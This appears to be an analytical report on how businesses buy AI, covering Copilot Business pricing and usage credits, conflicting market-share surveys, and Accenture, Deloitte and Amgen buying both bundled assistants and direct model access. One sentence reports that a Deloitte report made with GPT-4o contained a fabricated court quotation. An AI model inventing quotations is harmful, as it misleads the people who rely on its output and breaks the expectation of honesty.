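Microsoft introduced Copilot Business, a cheaper version of Copilot, in December 2025 for organisations with up to 300 seats. More than 99% of US firms have fewer than 250 employees, so almost all are small enough to buy it.

*Your SMB AI Opportunity Is Here*, a guide by the software distributor Pax8, says Microsoft 365 Copilot Business has the same features as the enterprise version, with no minimum number of seats. The list price is $21 per user per month on an annual plan, compared with $30 for enterprises, and a promotion reduces it to $18 until the end of 2026. Firms buy the product through a Microsoft reseller and need an eligible Microsoft plan, such as Business Basic or Business Standard, according to Licensing School's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Business in the Product Terms* (2026).

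Copilot is cheaper still when bundled with the office suite. Microsoft (2026) sells Business Standard with Copilot for $23.50, while buying the two separately would cost $32 even with the promotion. It also sells Business Basic with Copilot for $21 until the end of the year, the same as the list price of Copilot Business alone.

Microsoft told its resellers that this approach "shifts Copilot from optional to expected" and that small firms would choose which suite to buy rather than whether to add AI. Google did something similar with Gemini, but Microsoft's small customers can still buy the suite without the assistant.

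#### Default billing for usage

Microsoft postponed turning on usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business subscriptions from 2 November to 1 December 2026. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, reports that the new default also applies when a firm adds seats, upgrades to Copilot Business or transfers its subscription to another reseller.

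The licence still covers everyday work such as summarising a document or turning a meeting transcript into bullet points. Cowork and other agents that carry out long tasks use credits, which cost one cent each. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*, gives Microsoft's estimates of what different tasks use:

- A light task, such as writing a weekly status update from a few sources, uses up to 300 credits, or $3.
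- A medium task, such as preparing a briefing document, spreadsheet and presentation for a meeting, uses up to 700 credits, or $7.
- A heavy task, such as analysing months of product data, uses more than 700.

The default spending limit is 4,000 credits, or about $40, per user per month. That pays for 13 light tasks at the top of their range, or five medium ones. A firm with ten users on Business Standard with Copilot pays $235 a month for the licences, plus up to $400 for the credits its staff use. The reseller can change the limit or set it to zero, which turns off usage-based billing.

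John Snyder, who runs a Microsoft reseller, told Millward that the change was "unlikely to be a big deal" because the clients it affects already pay for Azure by use. Paying by use may be less familiar to a very small firm that has always paid a fixed price per user. If such a firm has no Azure subscription, Microsoft creates one when the firm buys the licence and bills credits to it. The firm's spending on Copilot is then split between an office software subscription and a cloud account.

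## Buyer surveys by investors and analysts

Venture capital firms, pollsters and trade publications survey business technology buyers. The leading AI supplier is Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft or Google, depending on the survey. In the best-known estimate, Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put Anthropic at 40% of business spending on language models in 2025 and OpenAI at 27%. Anthropic's accounts fit that estimate only under certain assumptions about what Menlo counted. The surveys are more useful for learning why firms choose a supplier, which payment records cannot show.

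### Menlo Ventures' estimate for 2025

Menlo published the estimate on 9 December 2025 (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). An independent research firm had surveyed 495 people between 7 and 25 November, all at US companies that already used AI. They were senior executives, heads of engineering or product, and technical leaders who help decide what AI their company buys.

The survey asked what share of each company's AI workloads used each model, not how much the company paid Anthropic or OpenAI. Menlo gave more weight to companies that ran AI on a larger scale, and compared the results with published financial figures where it could. It did not publish its weights, which can change the results a great deal. If one company uses Claude for 80% of its AI work and another uses it for 20%, the simple average is 50%, but Claude's share is about 75% if the first company counts ten times as much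 as the second.

Shares of workloads also differ from shares of spending, because some models cost much more than others. When Menlo Ventures (2025) asked the same question in July 2025, it described the answers as a measure of usage, "not spend", with Anthropic at 32% and OpenAI at 25%. In December, Menlo said the shares approximated dollars spent.

Menlo's later figures show that open-source models (its term for open-weight models) can have a much larger share of usage than of spending. In September 2026, these models processed 19% of US companies' tokens but received 4% of the spending, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. They cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for other models. For 2025, the figures were 11% of tokens and 6% of spending. Menlo's 2025 report had given open-source models 11% of the market, so at least that part of its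 market split seems to measure usage rather than spending.

The 40% covers only API spending, which Menlo put at $12.5 billion of a $37 billion total for generative AI. Menlo counted seats for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot separately, as general-purpose assistants, a category worth $7.2 billion. It did not divide that category by supplier. It also left out AI features built into existing software, presumably including Gemini in Google Workspace. The estimate therefore cannot show whether firms spend more on direct purchases or on bundled assistants.

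### The 2026 edition

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published on 3 November, raised its estimates of API spending share to 55% for Anthropic and 31% for OpenAI, and lowered Google's from 21% to 9%. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision makers for the report between 8 and 26 September.

Menlo estimated that businesses were spending $176.8 billion on AI, more than five times its figure for 2025. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) notes that the new estimate is a run rate, not money already spent. The share of companies paying for AI rose only from 55% to 65%, so most of the growth came from existing customers.

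A few of them accounted for much of it. Average spending was 4.7 times the previous year's level, but the median was 2.2 times.

Menlo has also revised its past totals as its definitions changed. In 2024 it estimated that year's spending at $13.8 billion. It lowered that estimate to $11.5 billion a year later, after removing the cost of running models, and to $8.5 billion in its 2026 edition. The 2026 edition also lowered the 2025 total from $37 billion to $33 billion. The $4 billion difference equals the amount the earlier report included for training models, so the new total probably excludes training.

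Firms' estimates of the AI market differ widely. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compares Menlo's estimate of $37 billion for 2025 with $307 billion from IDC and $1.478 trillion from Gartner. He attributes the gap to differences in what each firm includes.

### Checking the 40% against Anthropic's accounts

Menlo's estimate gives Anthropic 40% of $12.5 billion, or $5.0 billion. Anthropic recognised $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025, so the estimate appears to be only 9% too high.

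However, the $4.6 billion includes subscriptions, which the API estimate leaves out. Sacra does not separate subscription revenue from consumption billing for 2025. If consumption billing supplied 79% of revenue, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it brought in about $3.6 billion, and Menlo's estimate is $1.4 billion too high. Some of the $3.6 billion came from Claude Code, which Menlo had excluded from its API total in July, so the gap may be larger.

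Timing could account for the difference. Anthropic's revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and $2.0 billion in the fourth, so a run rate from the autumn would be well above the year's total. The table assumes that consumption supplied 79% of revenue throughout.

| Measure of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | Total | Consumption only | Menlo's $5.0 billion compared with consumption |
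|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised over the year | $4.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion higher |
| Third quarter multiplied by four | $5.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.6 billion higher |
| Fourth quarter multiplied by four | $8.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $1.4 billion lower |

Menlo's estimate therefore fits best as an annualised rate for early autumn 2025. Menlo wrote at the time that companies "spent" the money in 2025, which sounds like a total for the year, but 岳 describes the 2025 figure as annualised too. Menlo's figure of $1 billion for 2025 sales of the model developers' own coding agents also suggests an annualised rate. Futurum reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its launch in mid-2025, so it must have brought in much less than that over the calendar year.

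Sales through cloud providers are a less likely explanation for the gap. Anthropic reports these sales gross, counting everything buyers paid, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). If Menlo did the same, cloud sales don't contribute to the gap. If Menlo counted only what Anthropic kept, the comparable revenue would be lower than $3.6 billion and the gap would be wider.

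Menlo excluded "inference and model serving" by companies such as Amazon and Google. This could mean the fees for hosting other developers' models, or every sale of Claude through a cloud provider. The second reading would remove $2.2 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue from the comparison and leave Menlo's estimate more than three times too high. That reading is hard to believe, because people asked which models they used would have had no reason to leave out Claude on Amazon.

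Menlo used published finances to adjust its survey results, and news reports had given run-rate figures for Anthropic during 2025. The accounts can therefore test Menlo's final estimate but not the survey answers behind it, so even a close match would not prove that the survey was accurate. The accounts also cannot be used to check OpenAI's 27%, because OpenAI has not published its API revenue.

Menlo could also have reached its 2026 estimate from public reports, without a survey. It calculated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together were receiving $122.7 billion a year from businesses in September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at $67.8 billion a year, including sales to consumers. Half of OpenAI's run rate of nearly $50 billion came from businesses, and Microsoft and other partners may have sold another $20 billion of its models. These add up to about $113 billion, which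 leaves roughly $10 billion for Google, so the total is plausible.

### Surveys that include Microsoft and Google

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, published a very different result seven weeks after Menlo's 2025 report. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. An outside company had surveyed 100 executives at firms in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. All the firms had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and more than half had over 10,000 employees.

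The survey also found that Microsoft led in applications. Microsoft 365 Copilot was the leading chat assistant, although ChatGPT had narrowed the gap, and GitHub Copilot led in coding.

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 US managers and executives in three separate samples between 21 and 24 July 2026, and asked which AI products their organisation had approved or was using.

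| Approved or in use | 5,000 or more employees | 1,000 to 4,999 employees | Businesses of all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 73% | 82% | 45% |
| Google Gemini | 47% | 74% | 55% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 44% | 72% | 48% |

Anthropic's Claude was at 20% in the largest companies. Most of the businesses in the third sample had fewer than 100 employees, and Gemini was ahead among them. Many small firms get Gemini with Google Workspace, so bundling probably helped, although the survey had no question about how firms had obtained it.

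These figures cannot show which companies pay for Copilot, because a company that has approved the free Copilot Chat for its staff could count as a user, as could one that bought 100,000 seats. Some respondents may also have been thinking of GitHub Copilot.

Google also leads in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), but for a different reason. In September 2026, 68% of surveyed organisations that ran AI in production used "Google Cloud or Gemini", compared with 41% for OpenAI. The 68% would include firms that run another developer's model on Google's cloud.

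### Why the results differ so much

Most of the disagreement between Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz could come from which companies each firm surveyed. Menlo included start-ups that build products on models, while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large companies and excluded start-ups that make coding tools, which are among the heaviest users of Claude.

The choice of companies in a survey can change which vendor leads. Suppose ten large companies each spend $7 million a year on models, about the average in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, with 56% going to OpenAI and 18% to Anthropic. Adding one maker of coding tools that spends $50 million on Claude raises Anthropic's share to 52% and lowers OpenAI's to 33%. Surveys with and without that company would have different leaders, but both could be accurate.

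A survey of a few hundred people is unlikely to capture the largest buyers. The respondents to Menlo's 2026 survey together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic's five largest customers paid it about $8.3 billion in nine months. The result of a survey could change by many percentage points depending on whether the sample includes one such customer and how much weight that customer gets.

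The samples are also not random. Andreessen Horowitz warns that its respondents, who came from a research company's database, may work at firms further ahead with AI than most. Menlo's 2025 survey included only companies that already used AI. Morning Consult gives margins of error of two to four percentage points, but these cover only chance variation, not the possibility that its panel differs from other managers.

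Respondents may not know everything their company buys. In the Morning Consult survey, people at the largest companies reported less use of Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT than people at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees. Larger companies may be more cautious, as Morning Consult suggests, but a manager in a company of 50,000 can also easily be unaware of what another division uses. The 20% figure for Claude supports the second explanation, since half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. The two groups of companies are not identical, but both consist of large firms and the gap is wide.

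Each venture capital firm found that a company it had invested in was the leader. Both disclosed their investments, and Andreessen Horowitz checked its results against a panel of about 1,000 companies run by the data firm Yipit, which gave similar figures for how many companies use each supplier. The differences between the samples are enough to explain the opposite results without deliberate bias. But each firm chose whom to survey, how to weight the answers and which result to put first, and any of these choices could have favoured its own investment.

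#### Plans are poor guides to purchases

Surveys often ask what a company expects to do, and news reports can turn the answers into predictions about the market. Executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey expected OpenAI to get 53% of their model spending in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's total revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's. The executives' answers were badly wrong as a forecast for the whole market, but they may still have been right about their own companies, because the accounts do not show spending by the Global 2000 separately.

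Companies have also underestimated how much they would spend on AI. The firms in the Andreessen Horowitz survey had expected to spend an average of $3.9 million on AI applications but spent nearly $6 million. In Menlo's 2026 survey, the average company spent about two and a half times what it had planned, while the median company spent 1.2 times its plan. The typical buyer therefore came fairly close to its budget, and a small number of heavy users far exceeded theirs.

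Buyers' stated plans about suppliers are even less reliable. In the Morning Consult survey, 56% of decision makers at the largest companies thought their employer was likely to approve more AI products within a year, and 47% thought it was likely to cut down to fewer. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have given both answers.

### The reasons buyers give

Card and invoice data can show that a firm stopped paying Anthropic, but not whether the cause was price, a security review or a better model elsewhere. Surveys can collect those reasons, but few include a direct question about why a firm chose Copilot over ChatGPT or Claude, so most of the evidence is about AI suppliers in general.

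In the Morning Consult survey, 78% of decision makers at the largest companies called accuracy and quality very important, more than for any other factor. Security and privacy came next at 75%, followed by legal and compliance requirements at 73%. Total cost ranked eighth of 12 factors, at 52%. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI products in the past year, 49% cited better quality as a major reason, 48% cited security, and 22% cited lower cost.

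Firms that care about quality tend to buy directly from the developer, because they can then use a new model as soon as it comes out. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using one of its two newest models. Similarly, in Menlo's July 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, two thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, and only 11% had changed supplier. When the price of an older model fell, they generally moved to the best new one instead of saving money.

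Bundled assistants benefit from existing contracts. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 65% of companies preferred to buy AI from an established software supplier when they could, citing trust, integration with their existing systems, and simpler purchasing. A company that keeps its email and documents with Microsoft has already negotiated a contract and checked Microsoft's security, and it may have to do both again to buy from a new supplier.

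Security may be becoming less of an obstacle to direct purchases. About 80% of companies in the same survey were comfortable using models hosted by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. The others preferred to use a cloud provider or another route.

Employees also influence the choice, often before the IT department is involved. Menlo estimated in 2025 that 27% of spending on AI applications began with individual users, compared with 7% for traditional software. It thought the share could be close to 40% if workers who paid for tools like ChatGPT on their own cards were included. Trying a rival product can also change what employees want. In an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey, software developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points, on a scale from −100 to 100, after they had used Cursor.

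The low ranking of cost is the least convincing of these findings. Few Google Workspace customers bought Gemini while it cost extra. In Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), 44% of organisations named price as a reason for changing models, slightly more than the 42% that named performance. Attitudes to cost may be changing quickly. VentureBeat found that 23% of organisations considered the price per million tokens when choosing AI infrastructure in September 2026, up from 11% in August.

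Menlo mainly surveyed technical leaders and senior executives, and Morning Consult included managers who influence decisions but do not control a budget. People who help choose an AI product may care less about its price than those who have to pay for it, so a finance director might rank cost much higher.

Surveys disagree about which budgets fund AI spending. In Menlo's 2026 survey, 55% of additional AI spending came from new budget, about twice the share that Creative Strategies found. Another 22% came from existing software budgets, and more than half of that 22% went to established software companies whose customers were converting ordinary seats into AI products. SaaStr's figures imply that these conversions were worth about $18 billion a year, but that total includes suppliers such as Workday and ServiceNow as well as makers of office suites.

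## Firms that buy both, and frontier models inside bundled assistants

Many large companies have both a bundled assistant and a product from a model developer. In Morning Consult's July 2026 survey, 82% of respondents at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees said Copilot was approved or in use, and 72% said the same of ChatGPT Enterprise, so at least 54% named both. At companies with 5,000 or more employees, at least 17% named both.

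However, a firm can approve a product without paying for it. Announcements by individual firms are more specific, but most give the number of people who will get access to a product, which can be far higher than the number of seats the firm has paid for or the number its staff use.

### Accenture

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft announced that the consulting firm Accenture was rolling out Copilot to its workforce of about 743,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft reveals how Accenture deployed Copilot to 700,000+ users at Accenture* (2026). Nearly all of them already had the office suite that Copilot works in. Accenture's slide presentation *From AI to Agentic* (2026) lists 738,000 licences for E5, Microsoft's enterprise suite.

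Accenture's Copilot rollout grew from 300 people in August 2023 to 200,000 by the end of 2025, according to ITPro's *Accenture has been trialling Microsoft Copilot since 2023*. Quartz (2026) reported that Accenture had deployed it to 100,000 employees and committed to reaching about 200,000. The higher figure fits the usage data better, because Microsoft's *Accenture is rolling out Copilot to a workforce the size of Denver* gives a monthly usage rate for roughly 200,000 licences.

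| Copilot at Accenture | People or seats |
|---|---|
| Announced in April 2026 | 743,000 |
| Licensed by the end of 2025 | About 200,000 |
| Active in a month, within that group | 89%, or about 178,000 |
| Paid for in December 2026 | Not known |

The 178,000 active users are 24% of the 743,000 seats in the announcement. In June 2026, *Indian firms move from AI experimenting to core integration* (The Pioneer) described Accenture as still rolling out Copilot. At list price, 743,000 seats would cost $267 million a year and 200,000 would cost $72 million, so the announcement is a poor guide to what Accenture was paying Microsoft at the time.

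Accenture had already made agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 1 December 2025, Accenture (2025) announced that it would give ChatGPT Enterprise to "tens of thousands" of its staff. Later that month, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that tens of thousands of its developers would get Claude Code. Neither announcement included an exact number of seats, and the three groups could overlap.

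*Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal notice that limited Accenture's central spending on Claude to $29 of use per person per month from 1 October 2026. A user who needs more has to find a client project or team to pay for it. Some staff had been using $500 to $1,000 a month. A smaller group on a Premium plan gets $250 of use a week, or nearly $1,100 a month.

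The $29 is nearly the list price of a Copilot seat. At Opus 5.5 prices, it pays for 29 coding tasks that each read 200,000 tokens and write 10,000, which a busy engineer could finish in two days. Accenture also reviews Claude licences periodically and can reassign them, and one employee complained of losing access altogether. Accenture is therefore buying Copilot for nearly everyone and paying for heavy Claude use only where a project or role justifies the cost. This is close to Nadella's prediction that IT departments would pay for seats and other departments for consumption.

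Accenture is an unusual customer for these suppliers because it sells consulting on all their products and owns a technology services company, Avanade, jointly with Microsoft. Its chief information officer, Tony Leraris, told Microsoft that Accenture had adopted Copilot quickly partly so that staff could discuss it knowledgeably with clients. Many of the largest announced Copilot customers are in a similar position. The Pioneer reports that the Indian IT firms TCS, Infosys and Wipro had together passed 300,000 Copilot users by June 2026, and KPMG and EY are also among the biggest buyers. Unlike a retailer or a hospital, a firm that earns money by advising on AI has an added reason to buy several products.

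### Deloitte and Amgen

Deloitte, another consulting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. That figure doesn't measure how many of them use it. At Anthropic's self-service enterprise price of $20 per seat a month, 470,000 seats would cost about $113 million a year before usage charges, but Deloitte may have negotiated a lower price or agreed to pay only for what its staff use.

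Public evidence does not show whether Deloitte also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Deloitte has admitted using OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for a report to the Australian government. LeadDev, a technology site, reports that Deloitte gave the government a partial refund because the report contained errors, including a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Using GPT-4o this way counts as a direct purchase of a model, so Deloitte has used two developers' models but is not yet an example of a firm that has bought both a model and a bundled assistant.

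The drugmaker Amgen is a well-known example of a firm that supposedly left Copilot. Amgen's *From the Office to the Lab* (May 2024) described how a small Copilot experiment had grown to give 20,000 employees access. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Is Wowing Office Workers, Posing a Problem for Microsoft* (June 2025) reported that Amgen had expanded its use of ChatGPT earlier that year, after the product improved and staff said it helped them with research and with summarising scientific documents. Sean Bruich, a senior vice president, praised OpenAI for making its product "fun to use".

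Other outlets described this as a replacement. Mezha's *OpenAI takes customers from Microsoft, intensifying competition between partners* stated that Amgen had "switched" to ChatGPT. The evidence for a switch is thin, because expanding ChatGPT does not show that Amgen cancelled Copilot. IntuitionLabs' *Enterprise AI Rollout Case Study* (2026), which the technology vendor updated in October 2026, still describes both an expansion of Copilot from 300 to 20,000 licences and a company-wide expansion of ChatGPT Enterprise. It does not give the number of ChatGPT licences or of active users of either product. Amgen may well have let some Copilot seats lapse since 2025, but nobody has published a figure that would show it.

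Amgen's case still helps show why firms buy a second product. The company had already arranged Copilot for most of the staff who might want an assistant, but it also paid for ChatGPT because staff found ChatGPT better for particular tasks.

### Other developers' models inside Copilot

Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models and has since added Anthropic's. From 9 December 2026, it will turn Claude on by default for Copilot users in the UK (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*). Leraris said Accenture chose Copilot partly because it combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

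Most Copilot users no longer choose a model themselves. In October 2026, Nadella told investors that 90% of Copilot queries used "auto mode", which picks a model for each task to balance quality, speed and cost (Millward). Microsoft has not disclosed what share of queries goes to each developer's models. A worker with a Copilot seat could therefore be using Claude every day or hardly ever, and not know which.

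This arrangement also affects the customer counts. If a bank has 10,000 Copilot seats and auto mode sends a third of its queries to Claude, the bank's contract for that use is with Microsoft. The bank would not be among Anthropic's 11,900 large customers unless it also bought Claude separately.

Gemini in Google Workspace is a simpler case. Google makes both the suite and the models, so it has no outside developer to pay.

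### Following one payment

When a firm pays Microsoft for Copilot, the amount that reaches the model developer depends on whose model Copilot uses. Foley reported in April that Microsoft can use OpenAI's frontier models royalty-free until 2032 and no longer owes OpenAI a share of its revenue. When a Copilot query runs on an OpenAI model, Microsoft therefore pays for the computing, but OpenAI receives no revenue. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has disclosed a similar arrangement, so Microsoft presumably pays for the Claude tokens that Copilot uses.

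A firm can also buy Claude by name through Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic records the full price of these sales as revenue because, according to Axios, it considers itself responsible for delivering the product. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that recording only its own share would reduce revenue by 6% to 10%. Since 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers in the first half of 2026, the providers seem to keep 13% to 21% of those sales.

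The table shows where $100 of a firm's money goes on each of these routes. It assumes that Microsoft pays Anthropic $10 (an invented figure) for the Claude tokens used in $100 worth of Copilot, and that Microsoft keeps and records $15 of each $100 of Claude it sells through its cloud.

| What the firm buys for $100 | Microsoft's revenue | Developer's revenue | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, running only on OpenAI's models | $100 | $0 | $100 |
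| Copilot, running partly on Claude | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| Claude by name, through Microsoft's cloud | $15 | $100 | $115 |

In the second and third rows, the two suppliers' combined revenue is more than the firm spent. Each supplier records its own sales correctly, but the sum overstates business spending on AI. To measure that spending, a researcher has to count only what the final customer pays, which means leaving out Microsoft's payment to Anthropic in the second row and Microsoft's $15 in the third.

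Some of the money then goes back to the cloud providers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. If Anthropic spends $2 of the $10 in the second row on Microsoft's data centres, Microsoft also records that $2 as revenue, and the total rises to $112.

capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and estimates that close to half went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. So a good part of what a company paid for ChatGPT instead of Copilot that year still went to Microsoft, though Microsoft had to supply computing capacity in return.

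#### What the companies disclose

Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has published what Microsoft pays for Claude usage in customers' Copilot seats. According to Anthropic's filing, no customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic counts Microsoft as the customer for this usage, Microsoft paid it at most about $3.3 billion over that period. The actual amount could be a small fraction of that.

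A $1 billion figure that appeared in the press in October was Microsoft's projected 2026 spending on Anthropic's technology for its own staff, according to a report summarised in Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*. Microsoft has since cut that projection by a third, to about $670 million. The total includes Claude models that Microsoft employees use inside Copilot, but not customers' use of Claude, so it cannot fill the second row of the table.

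### Whether a bundled assistant is still less capable

A bundled assistant can run on a frontier model, since "frontier" describes the model and "bundled" describes how it is sold. Copilot customers now get models from the same two developers that sell to businesses directly. Copilot and the developers' own products still differ in who picks the model, how much use the price covers and how much their agents can do without extra payment.

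| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini in Google Workspace | Claude for enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's and Anthropic's, mostly through auto mode | Google's | Anthropic's, at a price that depends on the model |
| Usage | Seat fee covers everyday work; credits pay for long tasks | Allowances for costly features; an add-on raises them | Seat fee, then all use at API rates |
| Agents | Cowork for tasks with many steps; some coding and always-on agents need more than a seat | Workspace Studio for automating office tasks | Claude Code for programming; other agents for research, documents and recurring work |

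Auto mode matters most for the hardest tasks. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 for long and demanding projects, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10 (Sacra). A task that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs $2.50 on Fable and 50 cents on Sonnet. An engineer with a direct account can decide a task is worth the $2.50. Microsoft collects a fixed $30 for most Copilot use, which 12 such tasks on Fable would use up at those prices.

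Microsoft probably pays less than list price and has good reasons to keep customers satisfied with the results. But it also has an incentive to send routine work to cheaper models, and customers cannot easily check whether a better model would have given a better answer. The difference may not matter for summarising a meeting, but it could be considerable for a long programming task.

The agents are becoming more alike. In September, Anthropic began merging its agent product, Cowork, with Claude's chat. Claude can now create documents and slides and work inside Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Microsoft is adding coding tools to Copilot and charging by use for its longest tasks, as the developers do. An office worker who mainly drafts emails could do the job with any of these products. Copilot and Gemini still offer that worker mostly convenience, since they come inside programs that are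 already open.

### When one product replaces the other

The reasons to rely on a bundled assistant are largely administrative, since the firm already has the contract and the security review. Leraris said that Accenture wanted AI to reach employees where they already worked "instead of creating separate destinations". Copilot can search the 24 petabytes of data that Accenture keeps in Microsoft's file storage, and Accenture can turn off features in countries where they would break local rules.

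A fixed price is also easier to plan for. In a Wall Street Journal report that Kanchwala cites, only 11% of nearly 400 businesses could accurately forecast their AI spending. A firm with Copilot knows what its seats will cost each month, even if it has to set a separate limit on credits.

Meta and Microsoft provide the clearest evidence of replacement. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* describes them as two of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers. The number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 earlier in 2026 to about 30,000, mostly because Meta steered staff to its own coding tools. Microsoft directed its staff to GitHub Copilot, although engineers could still choose other models. But both companies make the product they switched to, which most firms cannot do. Both also moved programmers from one coding tool to another,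 so neither case shows that an office assistant can replace Claude Code.

### Why firms pay for both

Buying both can cost less than giving everyone the more expensive product. Suppose a firm has 900 office workers and 100 engineers. A Copilot seat costs $30 a month, and an engineer needs a $20 Claude seat and $420 of tokens. Suppose also that an office worker on Claude would cost $75 a month, the upper limit Anthropic's filing gives for the average user who doesn't code.

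| Purchase | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Copilot for all 1,000 | $30,000 |
| Copilot for all 1,000, and Claude for the engineers | $74,000 |
| Claude for all 1,000 | Up to $111,500 |

If the engineers need Claude Code, the second option saves the firm up to $37,500 a month compared with the third. The firm would save another $3,000 by not buying Copilot for the engineers, but they also write emails and attend meetings. Accenture's purchases roughly follow this pattern. The comparison doesn't include any extra work that office workers might get done with Claude, which could justify the higher price for some of them.

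Employees' preferences are a separate reason, though the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Amgen's staff liked ChatGPT, but in Accenture's survey of about 200,000 Copilot users, 84% said they would "deeply miss" Copilot. People who have one useful assistant will want to keep it, so this answer doesn't show whether they would prefer another. A firm could test this by giving the same staff both products for a few months and comparing how often they used each for the same kinds of work.

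Sales so far are more consistent with firms buying both products than with widespread replacement of one by the other. The number of Copilot seats doubled in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled and OpenAI's also grew. If bundled assistants were replacing direct purchases on a large scale, the developers' sales to firms would probably have slowed as Copilot spread. Some firms could still have switched in either direction without a visible effect on totals growing this fast.

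Firms also buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Most of Anthropic's customers in Ramp's data also pay OpenAI, which makes it easier to move work when one company raises its prices or falls behind. Nadella presents Copilot as another way to get this protection, because its auto mode can send work to whichever model is best at the time. This is an advantage over an assistant tied to a single developer, but the firm still depends on Microsoft, which sets the price, decides which models to offer and controls the software that chooses between them. A firm worried about that would also need a contract with a model developer and some work already running on that developer's models.
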